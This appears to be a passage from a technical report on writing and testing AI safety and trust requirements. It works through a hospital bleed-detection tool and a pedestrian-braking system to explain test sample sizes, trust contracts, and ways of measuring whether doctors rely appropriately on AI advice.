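The model alone produced too many false detections. The filter solved that problem but raised the miss rate almost eighteenfold. Nearly all the extra misses involved one of the three simulated pedestrians, a male construction worker. The system missed him 54 times without the filter and 2,600 times with it, while misses of the woman in the test rose only from 74 to 87. Perhaps the worker's clothes differed too much from those in the training data. The overall miss rate was still well under 7%, so the system passed, and Borg and colleagues focused their closer analysis on children instead.

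The requirement in the last row is 99%, but the test report used a pass mark of 97%, so a result of 97.7% counted as a pass. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but the complete system did not meet the written limit for this one. Any team could make this mistake, and keeping each limit in a single document that the test report refers to would prevent it.

It is also unclear how well the limits protect pedestrians. The team took the 93% from an example in the guidance it was following, then checked that it worked in practice. It did not derive the figure from an acceptable number of collisions. In the system tests, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which had barely slowed when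 it hit them. SMIRK still met its requirement, which was to brake and did not include avoiding the collision.

The hospital can instead start from its overall limit and work out how many bleeds the tool may miss. The limit allows 10 bleeds that both tool and doctor miss. Doctors must catch at least half of the tool's misses, so the tool may miss at most 20 bleeds in 500, or 4%. If the supplier could promise only 6%, the tool would miss 30 and doctors would have to catch two thirds of them.

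An anomaly filter's wrong rejections would also do less harm at the hospital. A scan tool can mark a rejected scan "not analysed" and leave it to the doctor, but if SMIRK's filter rejects an image of a real pedestrian, the car doesn't brake.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the hospital wants to test whether doctor and tool together miss fewer than 3% of bleeds. They read *n* scans with bleeds and miss none. If their true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a perfect score is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming each scan is independent of the others. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

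(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A true miss rate of about 10% is therefore compatible with no misses in 30 scans. To show a rate below 3%, the hospital needs 99 bleeds without a miss.

This test rarely passes anyone it shouldn't, but it also usually fails those it should pass. A doctor who dismisses 1% of the tool's correct flags (4.8 a year) and catches 60% of its misses (leaving 8) would miss 12.8 bleeds a year with the tool, or 2.56%, which is within the limit. But their chance of getting through 99 bleeds without a miss is 0.9744⁹⁹, or about 8%. Even the most careful doctor in the example, who misses only 4 bleeds a year with the tool, would fail more than half the time.

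A larger test can allow some misses. In every row below, a doctor and tool with a true miss rate of 3% or more would pass at most 5% of the time.

| Bleeds in the test | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.8% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2.56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 45% | 8% |
| 257 | 3 | 85% | 10% |
| 500 | 8 | 98% | 11% |
| 9,000 | 243 | almost 100% | about 81% |

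With 257 bleeds, the careful doctor has a good chance of passing. The doctor at 2.56% would need about 9,000 bleeds, which is 18 years of the hospital's cases. In practice, the hospital can't prove that a department just inside the limit meets it. A supplier who wants to show that it meets a 3% limit in a test of reasonable size should aim for a rate closer to 1%.

A failed test means only that the evidence is too weak to show that the department is within the limit. The hospital's yearly count, by contrast, can be within the limit even when the department's average is over it. A department that misses an average of 18 bleeds a year would still record 15 or fewer in more than one year out of four. The count shows whether the hospital met its limit that year, but it is much weaker evidence about the next year.

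The hospital's separate test uses just 100 bleeds that the tool missed, whereas an ordinary test would need 2,500 bleeds to include that many misses. The hospital then combines the result with the doctors' record on flagged scans, while the supplier keeps checking that the tool's miss rate stays near 4%.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble those the system will encounter later. SMIRK's 208,884 images provide far fewer independent cases, because the pedestrians in them are only three simulated figures and successive images are a tenth of a second apart. Once the filter rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it for the rest of the scenario, so one error can cause many misses. The hospital would have a similar problem if two doctors read all 500 scans, because the result would be weak evidence of how the other doctors would perform.

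### What an average can hide

A test result is usually an average over many cases, and systems with the same average can fail in different ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, 16 answers in all, the same five succeeded on an average of 85.8% of families.

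The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have answered about 70% of questions correctly on all 16 tries, since 0.978¹⁶ is 0.70. The actual figure was 92.4%, because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Other models were less consistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right on only some tries.

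The difference affects the choice of protective measures. Two scan tools might both miss 4% of bleeds. One misses a random 4% each time it runs, so running every scan twice would leave fewer than one missed bleed a year. The other always misses small bleeds close to the skull, so running it twice would not help. The hospital could find out which kind it has by requiring the supplier to run each test scan several times with slight changes, such as a small rotation, and to report how many bleeds the tool flagged in every run.

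Kelly and colleagues chose their questions partly because earlier models had answered them incorrectly, so the failure rates don't carry over to everyday use. The results also don't show that people are more reliable than models. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, but nobody tested whether they would answer the same questions correctly every time.

The paper also shows that a perfect test score does not establish a perfect success rate. Most of the models answered at least one question correctly in each of the 136 families, but Kelly and colleagues gave 97.3% as the lower bound for that success rate. The 3/*n* rule gives 97.8%, so their method is slightly more cautious.

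### Vague functions and opaque models

All these methods assume that people can say what the system is supposed to do. Habli uses the term *under-specificity* for the gap between what people want from an AI system and the specification its developers work from, and considers it one of two main obstacles to AI safety. Even the instruction "flag bleeding" leaves such a gap. Someone has to decide whether a tiny bleed from last year counts, and who is right when two specialists disagree about a shadow. If the supplier's test set leaves out every scan on which specialists disagreed, the 4% miss rate applies only to the easier scans.

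The gap is much wider for general-purpose models, whose developers often avoid naming a specific purpose. A hospital that asked a chatbot whether a scan looked all right would have no list of conditions the answer was supposed to cover. Habli adds that organisations using such models often can't examine the model and its training data well enough to estimate the likelihood of harm. They can still narrow the purpose by allowing the model to do only one defined task and testing it on that task. The evidence would then cover only that task, so a hospital that did this would have to prevent other uses.

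The other obstacle is opacity. Engineers who understand why a bridge holds 40 tonnes can work out how it will behave in a cold winter. But if nobody knows how a model recognises a bleed, nobody can be sure which changes will matter, and a new scanner or a different contrast setting could invalidate the test. The supplier can partly compensate by testing on more scanners, age groups and settings. However, the 3/*n* rule applies to each group separately, so showing a miss rate below 3% on each of five makes of scanner would take at least 495 bleeds instead of 99.

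### What formal proof can add

A mathematical proof can avoid the problem of sample size, because it covers every case that fits its assumptions. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which means checking whether developers built the system correctly, from validation, which means checking whether they built the right system. A proof is a strong form of verification. The scan tool's supplier might prove that the software never leaves a blank beside a scan it hasn't analysed, that every scan reaches the doctor's list, and that an old result never overwrites a newer one. Testing thousands of scans could miss the rare combination of events that breaks one of these rules.

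It is harder to see how anyone could prove that the tool flags every bleed. The proof would need an exact definition of a bleed in terms of pixels, but whether a patient is bleeding is a fact about the patient, not the image. Engineers can prove narrower things about a model, such as that no brightness change below a certain size will remove the flag from a particular scan. Such a result can support a requirement on consistency, but it doesn't show that the flag was right.

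Proofs also depend on assumptions about the world. The software may provably put every scan on the doctor's list, but that doesn't help a patient if no doctor is on duty to read it. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of engineers who work on vehicles and robots preferred to build confidence from several kinds of evidence, including simulation, operating data and monitoring, instead of trying to prove perfect performance. For the scan tool, developers could sensibly prove what the software does with each scan and measure how often the doctor and tool together find the bleeds.

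## Writing trust requirements and measuring reliance

"Doctors must trust the scan tool" doesn't answer Mayer and colleagues' question, "trust them to do what?" A usable trust requirement names who trusts, whom or what they trust, what they trust it to do, and under which conditions. The hospital might write these three:

| Who | Whom or what | To do what | Under which conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
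| Emergency doctors | The tool | Point to a real bleed when it flags a scan | Adult scans, on makes of scanner that the supplier tested |
| Emergency doctors | The tool | They do *not* trust it to rule out bleeding | Every scan |
| The head of the department | The supplier | Report any rise in the miss rate within a week | After every software update |

The second row requires doctors to withhold trust so that they keep reading the unflagged scans. The third is about a company, since software can't promise to report anything. By naming the tool or the supplier each time, the hospital can avoid the dispute over whether people can trust machines at all. Pink, Quilty and colleagues, in *Trust, Artificial Intelligence and Software Practitioners*, cite O'Neill's complaint that opinion polls don't show how people decide whether to trust particular parties "for particular matters". Similarly, a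 poll showing that most of the hospital's doctors trust AI wouldn't show how they decide whether to trust a particular tool for a particular task.

### Trust in a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call the thing people trust a system to do a *contract*. The contract can be unwritten, but they argue that nobody can usefully discuss trust in AI without making it explicit. Their definitions are:

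- A model is *trustworthy* to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person *trusts* the model to keep the contract if they believe it is capable of doing so and accept being vulnerable to what it does. Someone who sees no risk isn't trusting.
- A person *distrusts* the model if they believe it can't keep the contract and therefore don't accept that vulnerability.

The contract can require something other than correct answers. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time. Suppose it is usually right about one group of loan applicants and usually wrong about another, and an explanation shows the loan officer which group is which. The officer can now trust the model on the first group, although its accuracy hasn't changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness means that the user can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

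The same person can trust a system under one contract and distrust it under another. Jacovi and colleagues quote the researcher Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle a simple document and equally sure that it will crash on a long one. A single rating of his trust in the software wouldn't describe either belief. Conditions matter too, since a medical model may do well on cases like those in its training data and badly on rarer ones, even though the contract looks the same.

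A contract can also help people assess whether the system deserves their trust. *Trust in AI* (2022) proposes scoring a model on each contract by how likely a person thinks the model is to succeed, given evidence about its behaviour. It advises combining these scores with an analysis of the consequences before deciding how closely people should supervise the system.

### Whether the trust is warranted

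Writing down a contract doesn't make trust in it appropriate. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a person's beliefs about a system may be unrelated to how trustworthy it is. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

They give the example of a model with an attractive screen. Rich projects can afford both good design and good models, so the two often go together, and a user who trusts the model because of its screen will often be right. But the trust is unwarranted, because the user would trust the model just as much if it got worse. They cite a study showing that an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy. At the hospital, unwarranted trust might do no harm for years and then become dangerous when a software update doubled the number of cases the tool missed.

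Warranted trust can come from two sources. The user may understand how the model reaches its answers and find that it reasons as they think it should. Or they may have evidence from outside the model, such as an expert's opinion, its record in use, or a test. Trust based on outside evidence is only as good as the evaluation behind it. If the supplier tested the tool on easy scans, doctors who trusted the result would be relying on a poor test.

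Jacovi and colleagues propose a way to find out how much trust is warranted:

1. Measure users' trust.
2. Change how trustworthy the system really is, by damaging it, improving it or replacing it with something that is always right.
3. Measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

The hospital could do this with old scans. Suppose doctors use the tool on a few hundred, learning the right answer after each, and rate their trust in it at 4.9 out of 7. The supplier then secretly makes the tool miss 20% of bleeds instead of 4%, and the doctors work through a few hundred more. If their rating drops to 2, they are probably responding to the tool's performance, but if it stays at 4.9, they aren't.

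However, a drop doesn't show that the original level was right. Doctors whose rating fell from 6.5 to 5.5 would have noticed the change but would still place far too much trust in a tool that misses one bleed in five. Using old scans is also a problem under Jacovi and colleagues' definition of trust, since nobody comes to harm if the doctor is wrong. They criticise experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task. Of seven collections of language tasks that researchers often use to study explanations, they found only two or three that both took people real effort and had real consequences. The hospital can't damage the tool while treating patients, so it has to accept an approximate answer. Jacovi and colleagues describe methods for checking whether trust is warranted as underdeveloped.

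### What a questionnaire can tell a team

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. In a well-known questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), people rate 12 statements about a system, such as "I am wary of the system", from 1 to 7. Later researchers often use fewer statements. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four, based on earlier scales. One was "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, and the scale scored 0.89 out of a maximum of 1 for internal consistency. That is good evidence that the four statements measure the same thing, but not that they measure trust. Another of the four is about whether the AI keeps the user's "best interests in mind", and it's hard to know what a doctor would mean by agreeing with that about a tool that reads medical scans.

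Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, reports two further faults that Hoffman and colleagues found in their review of such scales. The scales assume that people have considerable experience with the system, so a doctor who answers on the first day can report little more than a first impression. They also treat trust as static, so Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring it several times. Pink and colleagues go further and regard trust as a feeling about what will happen next, which depends on circumstances, rather than a fixed quantity that a company can win. On their view, researchers should observe people at work as well as survey them.

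The wording of a survey can also affect the answers. Inie asked more than 450 people to choose between pairs of invented AI products, randomly giving them either fairly technical descriptions or descriptions written like excited news articles, and the wording influenced some people's judgements. A hospital that introduced its tool as "AI-powered diagnosis" might get a different score from one that called it "software that marks possible bleeds".

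Averaging trust scores can also hide important differences. Suppose one group of doctors rates their trust in the tool's flags at 6.5 and their trust in the absence of a flag at 3.3, while another group rates both at 4.9. Both groups average 4.9, but the first group's trust is much closer to what the hospital wants. Asking about each contract separately would show the difference.

People who report more trust tend to follow advice more often. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. But the study counted following the AI whether or not it was right, so the result doesn't show that people with higher ratings relied on it more sensibly.

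Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why people behave as they do. If doctors ignore the tool, the hospital needs to know whether they think it is inaccurate or just slow to load, and the usage records won't show which.

### Agreement and switching

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe three common ways to measure reliance from behaviour.

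**Agreement** is how often a person's final answer matches the system's. It is easy to record, but people can agree with a system without relying on it. A doctor at the hospital who never looked at the tool's output would find 456 of the 480 bleeds that the tool finds and miss 4 of the 20 that it misses, and so would agree with it on 460 of the 500 bleeds, or 92%.

**Switch fraction** fixes this by having people answer before they see the system's answer. It measures how often they switch to the system's answer when the two differ. The doctor who ignores the tool now scores zero. But a high score isn't necessarily good, because a switch counts the same whether the doctor corrects a mistake or abandons a correct finding.

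**Weight of advice** measures how far people move towards the system's figure when the answer is a number. If a doctor estimates that a bleed has a volume of 20 millilitres, the tool's figure is 40, and the doctor settles on 30, the weight is 0.5 because the doctor moved half of the way. The weight measures the tool's influence on the doctor, but not whether 30 is closer than 20 to the true volume.

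### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues wanted to measure whether people follow advice in the right cases. People answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start drop out, because nobody can tell from them whom the person relied on. The remaining cases give two ratios:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

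relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person keeps after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose the hospital tests its doctors on 1,050 bleeds, mixed with normal scans. The tool catches 1,000 of the bleeds and misses 50. The doctors first read the scans without the tool. They miss 50 of the 1,000 bleeds it caught and catch 40 of the 50 it missed, the same rates as in their ordinary work. They then see the tool's output.

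They correct their answer on 40 of the 50 bleeds that they missed and the tool caught, so relative AI reliance is 0.80. They keep their answer on 30 of the 40 bleeds that they caught and the tool missed, so relative self-reliance is 0.75.

The supplier then redesigns the screen, and the hospital repeats the test with comparable doctors and scans. Every measure below except the trust score covers only the 90 bleeds on which the doctor and the tool initially disagreed.

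| Measure | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Switch fraction | 50/90 = 56% | 85/90 = 94% |
| Relative AI reliance | 40/50 = 0.80 | 50/50 = 1.00 |
| Relative self-reliance | 30/40 = 0.75 | 5/40 = 0.125 |
| Right final answers | 70/90 = 78% | 55/90 = 61% |

The fourth row shows that when the tool fails to flag a bleed that a doctor has already found, the doctor now gives up the finding seven times out of eight. A manager who looked only at the first three rows would miss this and call the redesign a success, because doctors like the tool more, use its advice more, and no longer reject any correct flags. The trust score can't reveal the problem either, because doctors who accept everything and doctors who accept only correct flags could both be very happy with the tool.

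The last row leads to the right conclusion here, but only because of the mix of cases in the test. If the test had included 200 bleeds that doctors missed and the tool caught, instead of 50, the same behaviour would have raised the share of right answers from 79% to 85%. The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why a combined score needs careful interpretation. When people received explanations with the AI's advice, their overall score for appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they were better at telling right advice from wrong. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

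The two ratios can move in opposite directions in real experiments too. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation at all. The size of both effects is very uncertain, and the drop in self-reliance could be anywhere from 1% to 25%.

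Schemmer and colleagues tried their ratios on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of them saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw which words had influenced it. The results were:

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

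Highlighting the words seems to have helped people accept correct advice, although the result only just reached statistical significance. The small drop in self-reliance could easily be due to chance. Trust hardly differed between the groups, so a team that used only the questionnaire would have concluded that the highlighting did nothing.

The experiment was hard for participants because the researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time. Their standard for appropriate reliance was that a person and the AI together must do better than either does alone, and neither group met it. By the same standard, the hospital would have to miss fewer than 20 bleeds a year, since the tool alone misses 20. The hospital's own limit of 15 is stricter.

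The ratios also have weaknesses. They require a first answer without the tool, and a doctor who has just committed to "there is a bleed here" may defend that answer more firmly than one who sees the tool's output from the start. If doctors in ordinary work see the flag as soon as they open a scan, their true ratio may be lower than 0.75. The ratios also rest on few cases. Collecting those 40 cases took more than two years' worth of bleeds, yet a result of 30 out of 40 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere between about 0.60 and 0.86. Finally, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge, a score of 1 on both ratios is impossible if some of the tool's errors follow no pattern, because nobody can learn to spot those errors.

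The hospital should set a separate minimum for each ratio, so that a gain on one can't hide a loss on the other.

### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

There is no standard measure yet. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched two databases for experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice by what people did. They found 729 papers and kept 22, which they sorted by three views of the concept:

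- The *traditional* view, in 10 studies, compares the final answer with the advice, whatever the person thought beforehand.
- The *appropriateness* view, also in 10, is that of Schemmer and colleagues, and uses the two ratios.
- The *dominance* view, in 2, asks whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful, and also classifies the cases where person and AI agreed from the start.

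This choice can greatly change the measured overreliance. Before the redesign, the hospital's doctors gave up 10 bleeds that they had found and the tool had missed, and they failed to find another 10 that the tool also missed. On the traditional view, they followed the tool's wrong output on 20 of its 50 misses, so their overreliance is 40%. Schemmer and colleagues would leave out the 10 bleeds that the doctors never saw, which gives 10 out of 40, or 25%. A formula for overreliance in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides by all the disagreements instead, which gives 10 out of 90, or 11%. The same doctors could meet or fail a requirement such as "overreliance must stay below 20%" depending on the formula, so the requirement has to include the formula.

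Many of the 22 studies also reported measures that can't show whether reliance was appropriate. Eight used agreement and eight used switching. Accuracy was the most common measure overall, used in 16 studies, but a person can be accurate without using the advice.

In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay users or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, rather than people who would use such systems at work. Almost half of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. A radiologist has more skill than a crowd worker and much more to lose, and may rely on advice quite differently. The hospital therefore shouldn't take a target from these studies, but it can use their measures to collect its own figures.

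Raees and Papangelis also say that researchers can't tell from trust scores whether people rely on AI appropriately. They take this claim from earlier work and didn't test it. They also chose studies that measured behaviour, so their review isn't a good sample for estimating the link between trust scores and reliance. The claim is still plausible, because reliance changed in the hotel-review experiment while trust didn't, and a trust score contains no information about which advice was right.

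### Reliance as a decision under uncertainty

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictions. Suppose a doctor using an AI tool misses 22 bleeds a year, while the tool alone misses 20. The doctor would do better to follow the tool every time, which looks like underreliance. But if the tool also missed 18 of those 22 bleeds, counting case by case makes overreliance the main problem.

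The usual definition also relies on hindsight. If a doctor sensibly follows advice that was 95% likely to be right, the decision still counts as an error when the advice turns out to be wrong. The definition also treats all errors alike, whether the choice between the tool's judgment and the doctor's was close or obvious.

Guo and colleagues start by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the *reliance level* as the probability that a person adopts the AI's answer when it differs from their own, which is the switch fraction under another name. They then compare four scores, which they define as expected payoffs. For the hospital, the payoff could be one point for each bleed caught:

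- The **baseline** is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following oneself.
- The **benchmark** is what a perfectly rational person would score if they knew how likely the AI and the human were to be right in each case.
- The **constrained benchmark** is what that rational person would score if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did.
- The last score is what the **real people** achieved.

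The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources. Guo and colleagues express losses as shares of it:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − real score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In this framework, someone *over-relies* if their reliance level is higher than the rational person's.

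In the hospital's test, the tool was right in 50 of the 90 disagreements and the doctors were right in 40. Someone who always followed the tool would score 50, so that is the baseline. Someone who always knew which to believe would score 90.

| | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Times doctors followed the tool | 50 | 85 |
| Best possible score when following it that often | 90 | 55 |
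| Doctors' score | 70 | 55 |
| Reliance loss | (90 − 90)/40 = 0 | (90 − 55)/40 = 0.875 |
| Discrimination loss | (90 − 70)/40 = 0.50 | (55 − 55)/40 = 0 |

Before the redesign, doctors followed the tool as often as they should have, but in 10 cases they followed it when they should have trusted themselves, and in another 10 they did the reverse. Telling them to rely on it more or less would have been bad advice, because they needed help telling the cases apart. After the redesign, they follow the tool so often that they would score only 55 even if they chose the best cases to follow it in. The hospital now needs to get them to follow it less.

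The 90 is too high, since reaching it would require knowing the answer in every case. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, find the better policy for each group, and test it on data they didn't use to find it. The hospital should calculate both limits, or it may blame doctors for mistakes nobody could have avoided.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, which changed how some of the results look. In one, people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI so much better than they were that a rational person would have gained almost nothing by adding human judgement. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. In another, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected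 that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed it more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and did better when they estimated a probability than when they answered yes or no.

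Unlike the two ratios, the framework requires a team to put a value on each outcome, for example by deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed bleed. This is an advantage if it makes the team discuss those values, but the calculated losses will depend on the values chosen.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All these measures of appropriate reliance need a right answer to compare with. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that this is a problem for language models because a chatbot's reply can be partly right, users reach a result over many exchanges, and a question about a career or a relationship may have no correct answer. They suggest measuring how much of the model's text users keep in their final version, and how the model's influence builds up over a conversation. They also suggest recording whether users check the model's sources, and planting errors to see who notices.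 For questions without a correct answer, they would count reliance as appropriate if the user achieves what they wanted, and as overreliance otherwise.

Outcomes depend partly on luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) gives the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to believe the tool about the distance, so trust was well calibrated. But the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or phone someone with more experience, and nobody asked about those options.

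Benk and Sokol argue that measuring whether trust is calibrated presupposes three things:

- **A known right answer.** Somebody must be able to say whether the AI was correct. That is possible for the length of a path, but not for which path will turn out to be safe.
- **A stable standard.** The AI mustn't change the beliefs or preferences by which people judge it.
- **A fixed problem.** The goals and options must be settled in advance, so that only the choice to follow or not is left.

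They call problems that meet these conditions *small-world* and accept that calibration is useful in such problems. In *large-world* problems, people don't know all the possible outcomes, or even what they want. Deciding whether to follow the AI is then only one strategy among several, and people may first need help working out their goals and options. In their view, many experiments avoid this difficulty by turning large-world problems into artificial small-world ones.

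Benk and Sokol discuss two objections. The first is that people judge decisions by results, so most would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury, however good the reasoning was. They concede that this makes it hard to judge decisions by their process instead. The second is that calibration may only need better mathematics, such as Guo and colleagues' framework. Benk and Sokol reply that the framework assumes known values for every outcome and a single best way to decide, so it works only once the problem is settled. They claim that researchers apply calibration to problems it doesn't suit, not that trust is irrelevant.

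The reply is fair, but it limits the framework more than it refutes it. Whether a scan shows a bleed is close to a small-world question, because later scans and the patient's progress usually settle it. Benk and Sokol list medical diagnosis among the fields where researchers have extended calibration too far, which seems too strong for this part of diagnosis. Their point about a stable standard still applies. If the specialists who decide which scans really show a bleed can see the tool's output, they may drift towards agreeing with it, which would make both the tool and the doctors who follow it look better than they are, so the hospital should hide the output from these specialists.

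How to treat a bleed can be a large-world question. A 90-year-old with a small bleed might have surgery, stop taking blood thinners and risk a stroke, or go home to her family, and the best choice depends on what she wants, which she may not know yet. If the hospital bought a tool that recommended treatments, it couldn't calculate either ratio for a case like hers, because there would be no agreed right answer. Benk and Sokol offer an argument and a rough scheme but no tested measure. The hospital could still write checkable requirements. For example, it could require the doctor to record at least two options before seeing the tool's recommendation, and to note what the patient said about each.

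## Choosing design features when trust and safety conflict

The redesigned screen made the hospital's doctors trust the scan tool more and stop dismissing correct flags, but they also gave up most of the bleeds that they had found and the tool had missed. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many bleeds the department misses in total, which the hospital can work out from two rates:

missed bleeds a year = 500 × (0.04*w* + 0.96*d*)

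Here *w* is how often the doctor accepts a wrong all-clear (an unflagged scan that shows a bleed), and *d* is how often the doctor dismisses a correct flag. The 0.04 and 0.96 are the shares of bleeds the tool misses and finds.

Both rates follow from the two reliance ratios: relative AI reliance, the share of their own mistakes that doctors correct after right advice, and relative self-reliance, the share of their own right answers that they keep after wrong advice. Assume that nobody changes an answer when doctor and tool agree. A doctor reading alone overlooks 20% of the bleeds that the tool misses, and those stay missed. The doctor finds the other 80% but loses some of them by giving in to the tool. Of the bleeds that the tool flags, the doctor would have overlooked 5%, and recovers some of them by listening to it. So:

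*w* = 0.20 + 0.80 × (1 − relative self-reliance)

*d* = 0.05 × (1 − relative AI reliance)

| How doctors use the tool | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | *w* | *d* | Missed bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 28 |
| Selectively (before the redesign) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 12.8 |
| Almost always following it (after the redesign) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.90 | 0 | 18 |
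| The tool alone decides | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

Only selective use keeps the hospital within its limit of 15, so it should reject the redesign.

Putting the three formulas together gives a shorter one:

missed bleeds = 44 − 24 × relative AI reliance − 16 × relative self-reliance

The 24 are bleeds that the tool finds and a doctor alone would miss, and the 16 are bleeds that a doctor alone would find and the tool misses. A ten-point rise in relative AI reliance catches 2.4 more bleeds a year, while the same rise in self-reliance catches 1.6 more. These weights are specific to this tool and these doctors. With a weaker tool or better doctors, self-reliance would matter more, so a feature that helps one hospital could harm another.

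The formula also treats the doctors' own skill as fixed, but it may change. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that health professionals who rely on AI for a long time may lose some of their ability to diagnose. Suppose the share of the tool's misses that doctors can find unaided fell from 80% to 60%. Then *w* would rise to 0.55 and the department would miss 15.8 bleeds a year, which is over the limit, even though the tool and both ratios had not changed. The hospital should therefore test its doctors without the tool periodically.

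### Explanations and confidence displays

Designers have tried many features to help people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance, but none works reliably. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven positive influences on appropriate reliance, five negative ones and six with no clear effect. The negative influences are of little use to a designer because most are things like a difficult task or a poor first impression of the system. Features that helped included making people think before they accept advice and giving them a second opinion, while two common kinds of explanation and displays of the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect.

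Explanations let users look for flaws in an AI's reasoning, but in a study by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, they made medical students more likely to follow all of the AI's advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The 257 students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions and had a financial incentive to get them right. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

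On those figures, explanations improve accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time, as any tool worth buying should be. But the hospital's doctors dismiss only 4.8 correct flags a year, so a more persuasive tool can help them catch at most 4.8 more bleeds a year. Once doctors accept every correct flag, more persuasion can only make them accept more wrong all-clears, as the redesign did.

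A confidence display is supposed to be more selective, because it encourages users to follow some advice and doubt the rest. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that users accepted advice more often when the AI sounded sure, even if it was wrong, and that low confidence led them to reject advice that was right. So the display helps only if the confidence is accurate. Users also rated the AI as more useful when its confidence was high, so a supplier that asked customers which version they preferred would have some reason to overstate confidence.

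Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people predict whether an AI would be right, using confidence figures that were standard, too high, too low or reversed (high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong). With repeated experience, people learned to correct for the misleading figures. This is encouraging for tasks where people find out the right answer quickly and often. But at the hospital, the tool misses 20 bleeds a year across the whole department, and a doctor may learn of a miss weeks later or never, so each doctor has little experience to learn from.

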